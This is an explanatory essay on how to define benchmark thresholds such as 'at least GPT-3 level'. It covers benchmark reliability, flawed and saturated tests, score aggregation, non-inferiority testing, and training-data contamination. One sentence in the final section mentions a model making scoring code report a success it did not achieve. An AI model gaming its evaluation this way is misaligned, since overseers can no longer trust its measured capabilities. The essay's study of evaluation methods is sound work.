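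These results probably exaggerate the problem for "at least GPT-3 level". Many of the models that Dehghani and colleagues ranked were variants of the same design, so small differences could decide the order. A model far better than GPT-3 will pass on almost any sensible list of benchmarks, so the choice matters most for a candidate like Llama 2 7B, which is very slightly better.

Authors can reduce the effect of their choice by using more benchmarks. Adding questions to a single benchmark helps less. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied this with about 30,000 runs of AI agents on 22 benchmarks. They define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. Leaving out the effects of scaffolds, their formula for b benchmarks with n tasks each is:

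reliability = M / (M + B/b + T/(bn))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. B is the variance from some models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks, and T is the corresponding variance for individual tasks. Suppose M and B are both 1 and T is 10. One benchmark with 100 tasks then has a reliability of 1/(1 + 1 + 0.1), or about 0.48. Increasing the number of tasks to 1,000 raises the reliability only to about 0.50. Spreading the original 100 tasks over ten benchmarks raises it to 1/(1 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

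Those numbers are invented, but Hardy and colleagues' estimates show the same pattern. They project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Adding unlimited tasks to a single benchmark would raise it by at most about 0.10, because evaluators had run each benchmark with only two or three scaffolds. These estimates come from agent tasks, which differ a lot from the tests in the GPT-3 paper. They also caution that adding an arbitrary benchmark doesn't always help more than adding tasks. Still, a GPT-3 criterion with 1,000 questions from each of six different tests is likely to be more reliable than one with 6,000 trivia questions.

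### How benchmarks age

A benchmark's flaws can go unnoticed for years. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the project's code, and has to write a fix that passes automatic checks it can't see. OpenAI created this version in 2024 because the original, from 2023, contained unfair problems. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed fair.

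In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

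- In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the checks demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. In one case they looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the checks covered extra work. One description explained a single fault in a mathematics program, but the checks required fixes for three.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. If models could solve those problems only by having seen the answers, the highest possible score without having seen them would be about 84%, less than three points above the record. OpenAI also found signs of contamination in every model it examined. A criterion of "at least 90% on SWE-bench Verified" might therefore exclude a model that is excellent at programming and include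 one that has memorized the answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks, and a separate group of engineers flagged 249. Some tasks had checks that were too strict, as in the older test, while others had checks so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

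OpenAI has a stake in how people measure its models, but it was criticising a test it had built and another it had endorsed, which makes the audits more credible.

FrontierMath had similar trouble. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, the hardest, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

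These errors limited the score a model could get by answering correctly. If right answers to all 19 problems were marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on that version. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that the new model scored 98% after the correction. Part of the rise may come from the repairs to the test, so the difference between the scores may overstate how much the models improved.

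The corrected version soon stopped being useful for comparing frontier systems. On 12 September, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reported that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem still unsolved by AI. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them. By then Epoch AI had already announced a successor, FrontierMath Erdős, with 68 problems that no one had solved as of August 2026.

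Naming whichever test is popular at the time doesn't solve the problem of benchmarks ageing. In *Which language modelling benchmark will be most popular*, Tamay (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters in October 2020 to predict the most popular benchmark of 2022. The question resolved as ambiguous on 1 January 2023. Popularity could mean the number of papers that use a test, its leaderboard entries or its downloads, and the top test could easily differ between these measures.

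### Frozen lists and updated lists

A question's author can deal with ageing benchmarks by freezing the list when the question opens, or by letting a judge update it. Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #1* (2022) mostly froze its list. The market is about how many years will pass between AI reaching expert human performance on all major language benchmarks and AI having human-level language skills. Its author excluded benchmarks newer than 27 October 2022, the day the market opened. Older benchmarks could still be added for one year if someone convinced the author that they covered something missing, after which the list closed permanently.

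The dates are clear, but it's unclear which tests belong on the list of benchmarks. The list includes GLUE, TriviaQA, LAMBADA and a few others, plus "many more" and every benchmark in the papers on several model families. It also doesn't specify which version of each test counts.

Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* instead switches to an updated version if Epoch AI releases one "with comparable difficulty", and the forecaster Eli Lifland makes the final decision. On 9 May 2026, a month before the correction, traders gave only a 4% chance that the best score would reach 90% by the end of the year. If the market had kept the old version, the best score might never have reached 90%, however good the models became. But someone who had bet on a low score could argue that the new version isn't of "comparable difficulty", because problems are easier to get right when the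 answer key is correct.

| What happens | Frozen list | List that a judge may update |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds wrong answers | The errors stay in the test | The corrected version counts, but old scores no longer match it |
| A test becomes unavailable | Nobody can complete the comparison without a backup | The judge picks a substitute |
| The best systems saturate a test | A threshold set by a weaker system is unaffected | The judge may switch to a harder test and raise the threshold |
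| Someone publishes a better test | The list ignores it | The judge may add it if the reference system has a score |

For "at least GPT-3 level", the frozen list is better, because nobody can rerun GPT-3 on a new test and the threshold is low enough that it doesn't matter if frontier models saturate the benchmarks. The main risk is that a test disappears or turns out to be badly flawed. The "all benchmarks" market relied partly on its author's discretion, so a model that "completely blows GPT-3 out of the water" but skipped some minor benchmarks might still have counted. It is safer to name two or three reserve benchmarks in advance, in order, with GPT-3's score on each, and to state in the criterion that a reserve replaces any test that nobody can obtain or that its maintainers withdraw.

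An updated list makes more sense when the reference system is near the frontier and people can still run it on each new version. An author who uses one should say whether correcting wrong answers counts as a change in difficulty, since this was open to dispute in the FrontierMath market.

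## Combining scores and defining "at least" and "equivalent"

### "Some", "half" and "all"

A definition that uses a list of benchmarks must also specify how many of them a candidate has to match. When the list is long, both "some" and "all" give bad results.

Suppose a weak candidate has an independent 10% chance of matching GPT-3 on each of 20 benchmarks. The chance that it fails all 20 is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 12%, so it would match GPT-3 on at least one, and count as "equivalent on some benchmarks", 88% of the time. A much better candidate, with an independent 95% chance on each of 40 benchmarks, would match GPT-3 on all of them only 13% of the time (0.95<sup>40</sup>), so a threshold requiring a match on every benchmark would usually exclude it.

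The table gives the chance of passing four different rules on a list of 20 independent benchmarks.

| Rule | 10% chance on each | 50% chance on each | 95% chance on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 20 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| At least 10 of 20 | under 0.01% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| At least 18 of 20 | under 0.01% | 0.02% | 92% |
| All 20 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 36% |

The middle column describes a twin of GPT-3, such as a second model that OpenAI trained with the same recipe. On each test, it would beat GPT-3 about half the time, by luck. It would win all 20 tests only about once in a million tries, although it is at GPT-3 level by any sensible definition. It fails even the rule "at least half" 41% of the time. The trouble comes from counting a tiny shortfall as a loss, so allowing more failures doesn't really solve it, and each test needs a margin instead.

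Both extreme rules work better when benchmark results are correlated. If the results were perfectly correlated, the weak candidate would match GPT-3 on all 20 tests or on none, and its chance of passing "some" would fall from 88% to 10%. The strong candidate's chance of passing all 40 would rise from 13% to 95%. Real lists fall between perfect correlation and none. If the 20 tests formed five independent groups of four, with identical results within each group, the weak candidate would pass "some" 41% of the time. With eight such groups of five, the strong candidate would pass all 40 tests 66% of the time. But an author can't rely on much correlation, because a good list is designed to test different things.

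A short list of tests that allows one failure works fairly well. With six independent tests, a candidate with a 95% chance of passing each one passes all six 74% of the time and at least five 97% of the time. The weak candidate passes at least five about once in 18,000 tries.

### Who chooses the denominator

"Half" also depends on the number of tests that count. The Manifold market *Will a GPT-4 level efficient HRM based language model be released* concerns the hierarchical reasoning model (HRM), a network in which one part updates quickly to work out details and another updates slowly to guide it. The market would resolve yes if someone released an HRM language model with fewer than 100 billion parameters before February 2026 and it beat GPT-4 on at least half of the benchmarks in two tables of GPT-4's technical report plus TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, counting only those the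 new model "is tested on". In a copy from 14 October 2025, traders gave this a 9% chance.

Whoever reports the results therefore chooses how many tests count towards the score. A developer could meet the rule by running one test and winning it.

This matters in practice. In May 2026, three months after the deadline, *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented an HRM language model with 1 billion parameters that cost about $1,500 to train. Six of the tests it reports are also in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), although the test conditions may differ.

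| Test | HRM-Text 1B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.7 | 86.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.9 | 96.3 |
| HellaSwag | 63.4 | 95.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 72.4 | 87.5 |
| DROP (reading with some arithmetic) | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 | 92.0 |

HRM-Text won one test out of six, so it would have failed the market's rule. If Wang and colleagues had published only DROP and one other score, the model would have won half and passed. Of the 63 possible selections of one or more scores, six would pass. Wang and colleagues published every losing score too, so they clearly weren't selecting scores to get a better result.

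The one win is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues checked their training data for text from the tests and found that overlap may have raised the DROP score. On the 5,904 questions with no overlap, the model scored 81.1, 0.2 points above GPT-4's score on the whole test.

The simplest fix is to name the tests in advance and count a missing score as a loss. The "all benchmarks" market had the opposite problem, because a missing score could keep out a model that deserved to pass. An author can reduce that risk by choosing tests that are cheap to run and letting anyone submit results, so that a developer can't decide the outcome by not publishing scores.

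### Three claims to have matched GPT-3

Developers have used different rules to claim parity with GPT-3. Meta built OPT-175B to roughly match GPT-3 in size and performance, and *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) called the model "comparable to GPT-3". Meta ran it on 16 tests using GPT-3's prompts. Without worked examples, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tests, did worse on ARC-Challenge and the reading test MultiRC, and did better on WiC. On the other three, both model families' scores varied unpredictably with model size, probably because the tests were so small (one had only 56 questions).

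Zhang and colleagues also compared averages, but left out MultiRC and WiC because they seemed to favour one model disproportionately. This doesn't look self-serving, since one of the two favoured GPT-3 and the other favoured OPT, but they could only have noticed the pattern after seeing results. They also gave no number for "roughly matched". For tests with worked examples, they describe the two models' averages as similar in the text, but write in the graph's caption that OPT "lags behind".

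Meta later claimed that LLaMA-13B, a model with less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters, outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks. This majority rule gives a one-point win the same weight as a twenty-point loss, and a small test the same weight as a large one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) illustrates the problem with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought wins two tests out of three, by 3.1 points in coding and 2.7 points in multilingual mathematics. Galleon wins the third, the MATH mathematics test, by 2.5 points. But the coding test has only 164 questions, while MATH has 5,000. A proper analysis shows that only Galleon's win is hard to explain by luck.

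MosaicML, a company that sold model training, relied on a scaling law to claim that a model of "GPT-3 quality" could be trained for $450,000. *Mosaic LLMs* (Venigalla and Li) defined quality as the loss that law predicted, where loss measures how badly a model predicts each token of a text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, had a predicted loss of 2.078 (a perplexity of 7.99). A model with 30 billion parameters and 610 billion tokens had a slightly better predicted loss of 2.071 (a perplexity of 7.93) and needed 65% less computation.

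MosaicML was still training the model at the time of this claim, so the claim was a prediction. It concerned only average next-token performance, so even if it was accurate, the model could have matched GPT-3's loss and still done much worse at, say, trivia. MosaicML later finished a model of that size. In its announcement, AIwire's *MosaicML Releases Open-Source MPT-30B LLMs* (2023), the company claimed that the MPT-30B models "surpass the quality of the original GPT-3".

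A forecaster could have accepted any of the three claims as "GPT-3 level" or rejected all of them. OPT passes under a loose average but fails under an "all" rule. LLaMA-13B passes under a "most" rule. The MosaicML model passes only if a prediction counts as evidence.

### What an average can hide

Averages and majorities can give opposite verdicts. The table compares GPT-3's few-shot scores on four tests with those of two invented candidates.

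| Test | GPT-3 | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 86.4 | 70 | 87 |
| TriviaQA | 71.2 | 60 | 72 |
| CoQA | 85.0 | 80 | 86 |
| RACE-h | 46.8 | 86 | 19 |
| Average | 72.4 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Tests won | | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Candidate A beats GPT-3 on average because it scores very high on one exam. Candidate B outscores GPT-3 on most of the tests but does worse than random guessing on RACE-h, a four-choice test. Neither seems like a safe replacement for GPT-3. Requiring a minimum score on every test would exclude both.

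In a raw average, a test on which systems score from 20% to 90% affects the ranking far more than one on which they score from 70% to 75%, regardless of which test is more important. Chance correction helps a little because it gives every test the same zero point.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An average also requires every system to have taken the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, gets around this by estimating how difficult each benchmark is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they applied to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark with a logistic curve:

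score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer adjusts C, D and α until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Many sets of values fit equally well, since adding 1 to every C and every D leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's D to 0 and its α to 1.

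On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For WinoGrande, the formula predicts a score of 1/(1 + e<sup>−1.60</sup>), or 83%, for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. GPT-4 actually scored 87.5%, about four points above the prediction. For a hypothetical harder test with D = 2.5 and α = 4, the formula predicts 3% for GPT-4 and 65% for GPT-5. The same gap in capability therefore produces a predicted difference of 10 points on WinoGrande and 62 points on the harder test.

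The formula can also be used to estimate capability from a score. If a candidate scores 40% on the hard test, its capability is 2.5 + ln(0.4/0.6)/4, or about 2.40, which is well above GPT-4's, even if GPT-4 was never given that test. In practice, a single score is not enough for a reliable estimate, and Ho and colleagues leave out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

This method is appealing for defining "at least GPT-3 level" because GPT-3 can't be run on new tests. But its curve starts at 0%, so it doesn't account for guessing. WinoGrande has two options per question, so random guessing scores 50%. The method converts that score to a capability of 0, the same capability it gives a model that can actually solve half of the questions on a harder test of difficulty 0.

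A single number also hides a system's strengths and weaknesses. Suppose a coding test and an image test both have D = 2 and α = 2. An all-rounder scores 50% on each, and a specialist scores 88% on coding and 12% on images. The best-fitting capability is 2 for both, though the difference would matter to anyone who needs a system to read photographs.

This happens with real models, although less dramatically. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which two numbers per model explained most of the variation in scores. The first was roughly general capability, and the second, which the analyst called "Claudiness", was strong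 coding with weak vision and mathematics.

The choice of benchmarks still matters. Splitting one benchmark into two halves and entering both gives it about twice the weight, even though the questions are the same.

Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale, with a confidence interval for each model. GPT-5 scores 150.0 (147.3 to 156.3) and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scores 146.5 (143.4 to 153.2), so their intervals overlap by almost six points. The two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 looks small by comparison. A criterion that uses the index should therefore specify a margin, and it should name the edition because adding new scores changes the fit and can shift every model's score. If the author cares about more than one field, the criterion should also set a floor on a few individual tests.

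### Turning "at least" into a test

Suppose GPT-3 gets 60% of 500 questions right and a candidate gets 58%. To decide whether the candidate is "at least as good", an author needs to know how much of the gap could be luck and how large a gap is acceptable.

The standard error is the typical amount by which luck would change a score if the test had used another random sample of similar questions. Replacing c with the score s in the earlier formula for random guessing gives √(s(1 − s)/n), or 2.2 points for both systems here. Miller combines the standard errors of two separately tested systems by adding their squares and taking the square root. The standard error of the difference between the scores is therefore √(2.2² + 2.2²), or 3.1 points.

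A one-sided 95% lower bound is the difference minus 1.645 standard errors, or −2 − 1.645 × 3.1 = −7.1. If the candidate were really more than 7.1 points worse than GPT-3, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. The candidate passes with a margin of 10 points, because −7.1 is above −10, but fails with a margin of 5 points. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and it is the most natural way to interpret "at least as good".

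"Equivalent" adds an upper limit, because the candidate must also not be much better. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one for each limit. In practice, this means checking whether the whole 90% interval lies within the margin on both sides. Here the interval runs from −7.1 to +3.1, so the two systems are equivalent within 10 points but not within 5. A candidate that scores 70% has an interval from +5.1 to +14.9, so it easily passes "at least" but fails "equivalent within 10 points".

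Without a margin, the test becomes far too strict. The lower bound would have to be above zero, so a candidate would have to be shown to be better than GPT-3, and a model exactly as capable as GPT-3 would pass only 5% of the time.

A simpler rule compares the two scores directly and ignores luck, so with a 5-point margin, 58% passes. The choice between this rule and the non-inferiority test depends on whether it is worse to fail a model that is as good as GPT-3 or to pass one that isn't. On 500 questions with a 5-point margin, a model exactly as good as GPT-3 passes the simple rule about 95% of the time and the non-inferiority test only about half the time. A model that is really seven points worse passes the simple rule about 26% of the time and the non-inferiority test about 1% of the time. The simple rule seems good enough for a forecasting question with several large tests, and anyone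 can apply it without a calculator.

Safety rules need the reverse of the non-inferiority test. If models that reach the threshold need safeguards, the developer should have to show that a new model is below it. In the example, the upper bound is +3.1 points, so the developer can't rule out that the candidate is better than the reference system, and the safeguards should apply.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

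Researchers often call two systems equal because a test found no significant difference between them. But the smaller the test, the more likely it is to miss a real difference. Suppose GPT-3 answers 30 of 50 questions correctly and the candidate answers 21. The candidate is 18 points behind, but with so few questions the standard error is 9.8 points. The gap is therefore 1.83 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 that a two-sided test at the 5% level requires. A developer could truthfully report "no significant difference from GPT-3", although the data are compatible with a candidate 34 points worse. With the same percentages on 500 questions, the gap would be almost six standard errors.

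A very large test has the opposite effect, because even a trivial gap becomes significant. The table applies the different rules to four cases.

| Candidate and GPT-3 | Questions | 90% interval | Significantly different at 5%? | "At least", 5-point margin | "Equivalent", 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% and 60% | 50 | −34.2 to −1.8 | No | Fails | Fails |
| 58% and 60% | 500 | −7.1 to +3.1 | No | Fails | Fails |
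| 58% and 60% | 5,000 | −3.6 to −0.4 | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| 70% and 60% | 500 | +5.1 to +14.9 | Yes | Passes | Fails |

In the third row, the candidate is almost certainly worse than GPT-3, but by too little to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports four real cases of this. Four models did significantly better in one language than in the other, but by no more than 4.8 points, which was within the 10-point difference allowed for equivalence. The paper calls these results "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

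Such care is still unusual. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, a copy shrunk to run more cheaply, was equivalent to its original. None stated a numerical margin in advance or came with question-by-question results from the supporting tests. The sample is small, and Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, but readers had no standard against which to check them.

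### How many questions it takes

Miller calculates that a test needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, under assumptions that seem reasonable for two similar models. On a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, evaluators could reliably detect only differences of at least 13.2 points. Asking each question ten times and averaging the scores would reduce that to 7.5 points.

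Many reading tests ask several questions about the same passage. These questions aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller took this into account, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. HRM-Text's 1.3-point lead over GPT-4 on DROP is about one standard error of that size, before adding any uncertainty about GPT-4's own score. CoQA, one of the tests where GPT-3 did relatively well, also asks several questions about each passage.

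Question-by-question results make a comparison more precise, because both systems tend to get the same questions wrong. In the example with 500 questions, suppose GPT-3 and the candidate disagree on 70 of them. GPT-3 alone answers 40 correctly and the candidate alone answers 30, so the gap is still two points. But the standard error of the paired difference is only 1.7 points, which raises the lower bound from −7.1 to −4.7. The candidate now passes the 5-point margin with the same scores. Evaluators often have only GPT-3's total score, so they have to use the less precise calculation.

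Singh works out how many questions a paired equivalence test needs, based on how often compressed models disagree with their originals:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √p / m)<sup>2</sup>

Here p is the share of questions that only one of the two systems answers correctly, and m is the margin. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions required. On MMLU, where p is typically 0.14, a margin of 3 points requires 962 questions, 2 points requires 2,164 and 1 point requires 8,656.

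These numbers are probably too low for "equivalent". The formula gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of success if the systems are truly equal, but the candidate has only about a 60% chance of passing both. Raising that to 80% takes about 39% more questions, or roughly 3,000 on MMLU with a 2-point margin. The formula is fine for "at least", which needs only one of the tests. Two unrelated systems will also disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy, which further raises the number of questions needed.

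### Choosing the margin before the results

The margin can decide the outcome, so whoever writes the criterion has to set it before anyone sees the scores. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends declaring the largest gap that still counts as "the same", and choosing it on substantive grounds instead of picking a round number. It checks the margin against a 95% interval, which is a little stricter than the 90% interval above, so a criterion should specify which interval applies.

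Two recent papers show why it matters when an equivalence margin is chosen. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a 5-point margin in advance. Its system, built on GPT-5.3-chat, was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin, but to Claude Opus 4.6 only within 7 points, so the paper claimed only "near-parity" with Opus. A margin chosen after seeing the results could have been 7 points, which would have let the paper claim equivalence to both. *PRISM* (2026) used a 7-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known. All five of the comparisons it checked passed, but the paper labelled the analysis exploratory and warned that nobody had independently shown 7 points to be negligible.

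Another way is to report the smallest margin that the data support and let readers judge whether it is small enough. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this. For the 58% candidate, that margin would be 7.1 points. This is a good way to publish a result, but it can't resolve a bet, because the two sides would argue about whether 7.1 points is small enough.

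For "at least GPT-3 level", GPT-3's lead over guessing is a sensible basis for deciding how far below GPT-3's score a candidate may fall. GPT-3 scored 69.0% on RTE, a two-choice test where guessing scores 50%. A 10-point margin would admit a candidate that scored 59%, whose lead over guessing is less than half of GPT-3's. On HellaSwag, where GPT-3's lead is 54 points, the same margin is less than a fifth of that lead. An author could set the margin at a fifth of the lead on every test, which comes to 3.8 points on RTE and 10.9 on HellaSwag.

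The rule for combining tests also affects the risk of error. Suppose a candidate's true ability is exactly at the margin on each of 20 independent tests. It has a 5% chance of passing each non-inferiority test by luck, and a 64% chance of passing at least one. Each test therefore needs to be stricter if the candidate only has to pass some of the benchmarks. This isn't necessary if it has to pass all of them, because it would have to be lucky every time.

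### "90% as good as o4-mini"

Some authors express the margin as a percentage of the reference system's score. *ChatGLM* (2024) reports that GLM-4, a Chinese language model, "achieves 96.3% of GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU". GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so GLM-4 scored about 83.2%. The same gap sounds much larger when expressed in mistakes, since GLM-4 made 24% more of them than GPT-4.

Manifold's *Can model 90% as good as o4-mini be created with open source* tries to define its threshold more rigorously. The market is about whether someone can reach that level with $500 of computing and an open-weight model from June 2025 or earlier. It defines "90% as good" as a Cohen's d of at most 0.32 between the two systems' task scores over five runs of AgentBench, a set of tasks for AI agents. The market stood at 18% in a copy of the page from 9 May 2026.

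Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the individual scores are. A given d doesn't correspond to a fixed percentage of the reference model's score, such as 90%. Suppose o4-mini averages 40% on the tasks, so 90% of its score is 36%. If the standard deviation is 25 points, because some tasks are far easier than others, the rule allows a gap of 0.32 × 25 = 8 points. A candidate would then pass with 32%, which is 80% of o4-mini's score. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, the allowed gap is 1.6 points, and the candidate needs 38.4%, or 96% of o4-mini's score.

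Erratic performance can make it easier for a candidate to qualify under this rule. The usual version of Cohen's d uses a standard deviation pooled from both systems. If both have a standard deviation of 20 points, the allowed gap is 6.4 points. If the candidate's standard deviation rises to 40 because it scores very high on some tasks and very low on others, the pooled value is 31.6 and the allowed gap grows to 10.1 points. The market's text also doesn't specify whether the "difference" is signed or absolute. If it is absolute, a candidate much better than o4-mini would fail.

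The definition is still better than none, since two people who apply the same formula to the same scores would get the same number. But a trader who reads only the title will be betting on something other than what the definition measures.

Percentages of an index score are no better, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary and ratios between scores are therefore meaningless. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 2.22 and o4-mini scores 2.47, so Claude's score is 90% of o4-mini's. On the scale that Epoch AI publishes, the same two models score 141.8 and 146.5, so the percentage is 97%.

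Setting a threshold as a percentage of GPT-3's score makes sense only if zero means no ability, and chance-corrected scores come closest to that. GPT-3's 46.8% on RACE-h corresponds to a corrected score of 0.29, and 90% of that is 0.26, or a raw score of 44.6%. Taking 90% of the raw score would give 42.1%, because it also takes a tenth off the 25 points anyone can get by guessing. Stating the resulting score in the criterion instead of the percentage is clearer still.

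## How a threshold is met without the capability

A margin and a confidence interval protect a comparison from luck, but they don't help when something else lets a candidate score high enough without the capability. Its developer may have trained it on the test or published only the best of many results. The model may also imitate a stronger one well enough to get high ratings from judges, or make the scoring code report a success it didn't achieve.

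### Training on reworded questions

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training text for long runs of words that also occur in the test. The GPT-3 paper counted 13 consecutive shared words as an overlap. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, studied what such a search misses. They had a language model reword the questions of several tests until an overlap check no longer detected them. For instance, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". They then trained small models on the reworded questions and tested those models on the original versions, including HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

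| Test | Model | Before | After | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 | 92.0 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 | 67.0 |

The small models came within half a point of GPT-4 on MMLU and beat it on the other two tests, so they would meet most definitions of "GPT-4 level" that rely on these scores. Training on translated questions worked almost as well as training on reworded ones. Llama 2 13B scored 80.9% on MMLU after training on a Chinese version of the questions.

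In 2023, a score like that from a model with 13 billion parameters was suspicious in itself. It is less suspicious now that the much smaller HRM-Text does well on GSM8K, so an author can't simply disqualify small models that score surprisingly high.

Contamination also happens by accident. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 training examples that an OpenAI model had generated. A developer who trained on CodeAlpaca probably wouldn't have known that it contained about an eighth of the test.

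### How well checks for memorisation work

Some criteria try to exclude contaminated models. The Manifold market *Is scale unnecessary for intelligence* is on whether a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters will score above 75% on GPQA, 80% on SWE-bench Verified and 95% on MATH before 2030. The market's creator will check for memorised answers with whatever tools exist at the time, and will disqualify the model if "verbatim memorization obviously happened".

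The word "verbatim" lets through models like the ones in the table, which had never seen the original wording. "Obviously" weakens the rule further by settling every doubtful case in the candidate's favour. The market also lets the model look things up in a fixed database without requiring that the database exclude the answers. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, OpenAI found contamination so widespread that a strict judge might have to disqualify almost every strong candidate.

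A common way to check whether a model saw a test question in training is to give it the beginning and see whether it continues word for word. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) found that such checks make errors in both directions. Models can reproduce text that they never saw in training, presumably more often when little of it is left to guess. If a question begins "Two angles of a triangle measure 50 and 60 degrees. What is the size of the third", any decent model will write "angle". And a model that trained on reworded questions may not reproduce the originals.

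Other checks use different evidence, such as the probability the model assigns to the test's text, but they aren't reliable enough either. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried several methods and found that they solved only 201 of 335 detection problems, or 60%. None reliably identified which part of a benchmark a model had trained on. Many benchmarks include practice questions that developers are allowed to use, so a check that confuses these with the test questions would disqualify a model whose developer followed the rules. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) attributes the failures to two causes. Sometimes the clean text that researchers use for comparison differs from the test in style or subject, and the method detects that difference instead of contamination. Other times the sample is too small to support a conclusion.

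Reasoning models are particularly difficult to check for contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that later training can leave little trace of earlier contamination. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that checks based on probabilities don't work for contamination during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. It proposes a different check for that stage.

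A memorisation check therefore shouldn't decide a bet by itself. Records of what a model trained on are better evidence, and *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* recommends them as the main basis for claims that a test is clean. With the training text, even reworded test questions are easy to find. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each test question with the most similar training texts, and it caught nearly all the rewordings. But requiring such records excludes most closed models, which matters little for a question about open models but is a serious problem for one about the whole industry.

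Dates can sometimes replace records of a model's training data, since the model can't have trained on a test released after that data ended. This doesn't help with "at least GPT-3 level", because the tests in the GPT-3 paper are older than any candidate model from 2026.

### New questions

Yang and colleagues recommend replacing fixed tests with new questions that evaluators use only once. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) offers some evidence that this works. It hid parts of multiple-choice questions and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill them in. All three filled in the hidden parts correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on questions from three existing benchmarks. The new questions might have been less predictable, so the result doesn't prove that the models had memorised the old ones.

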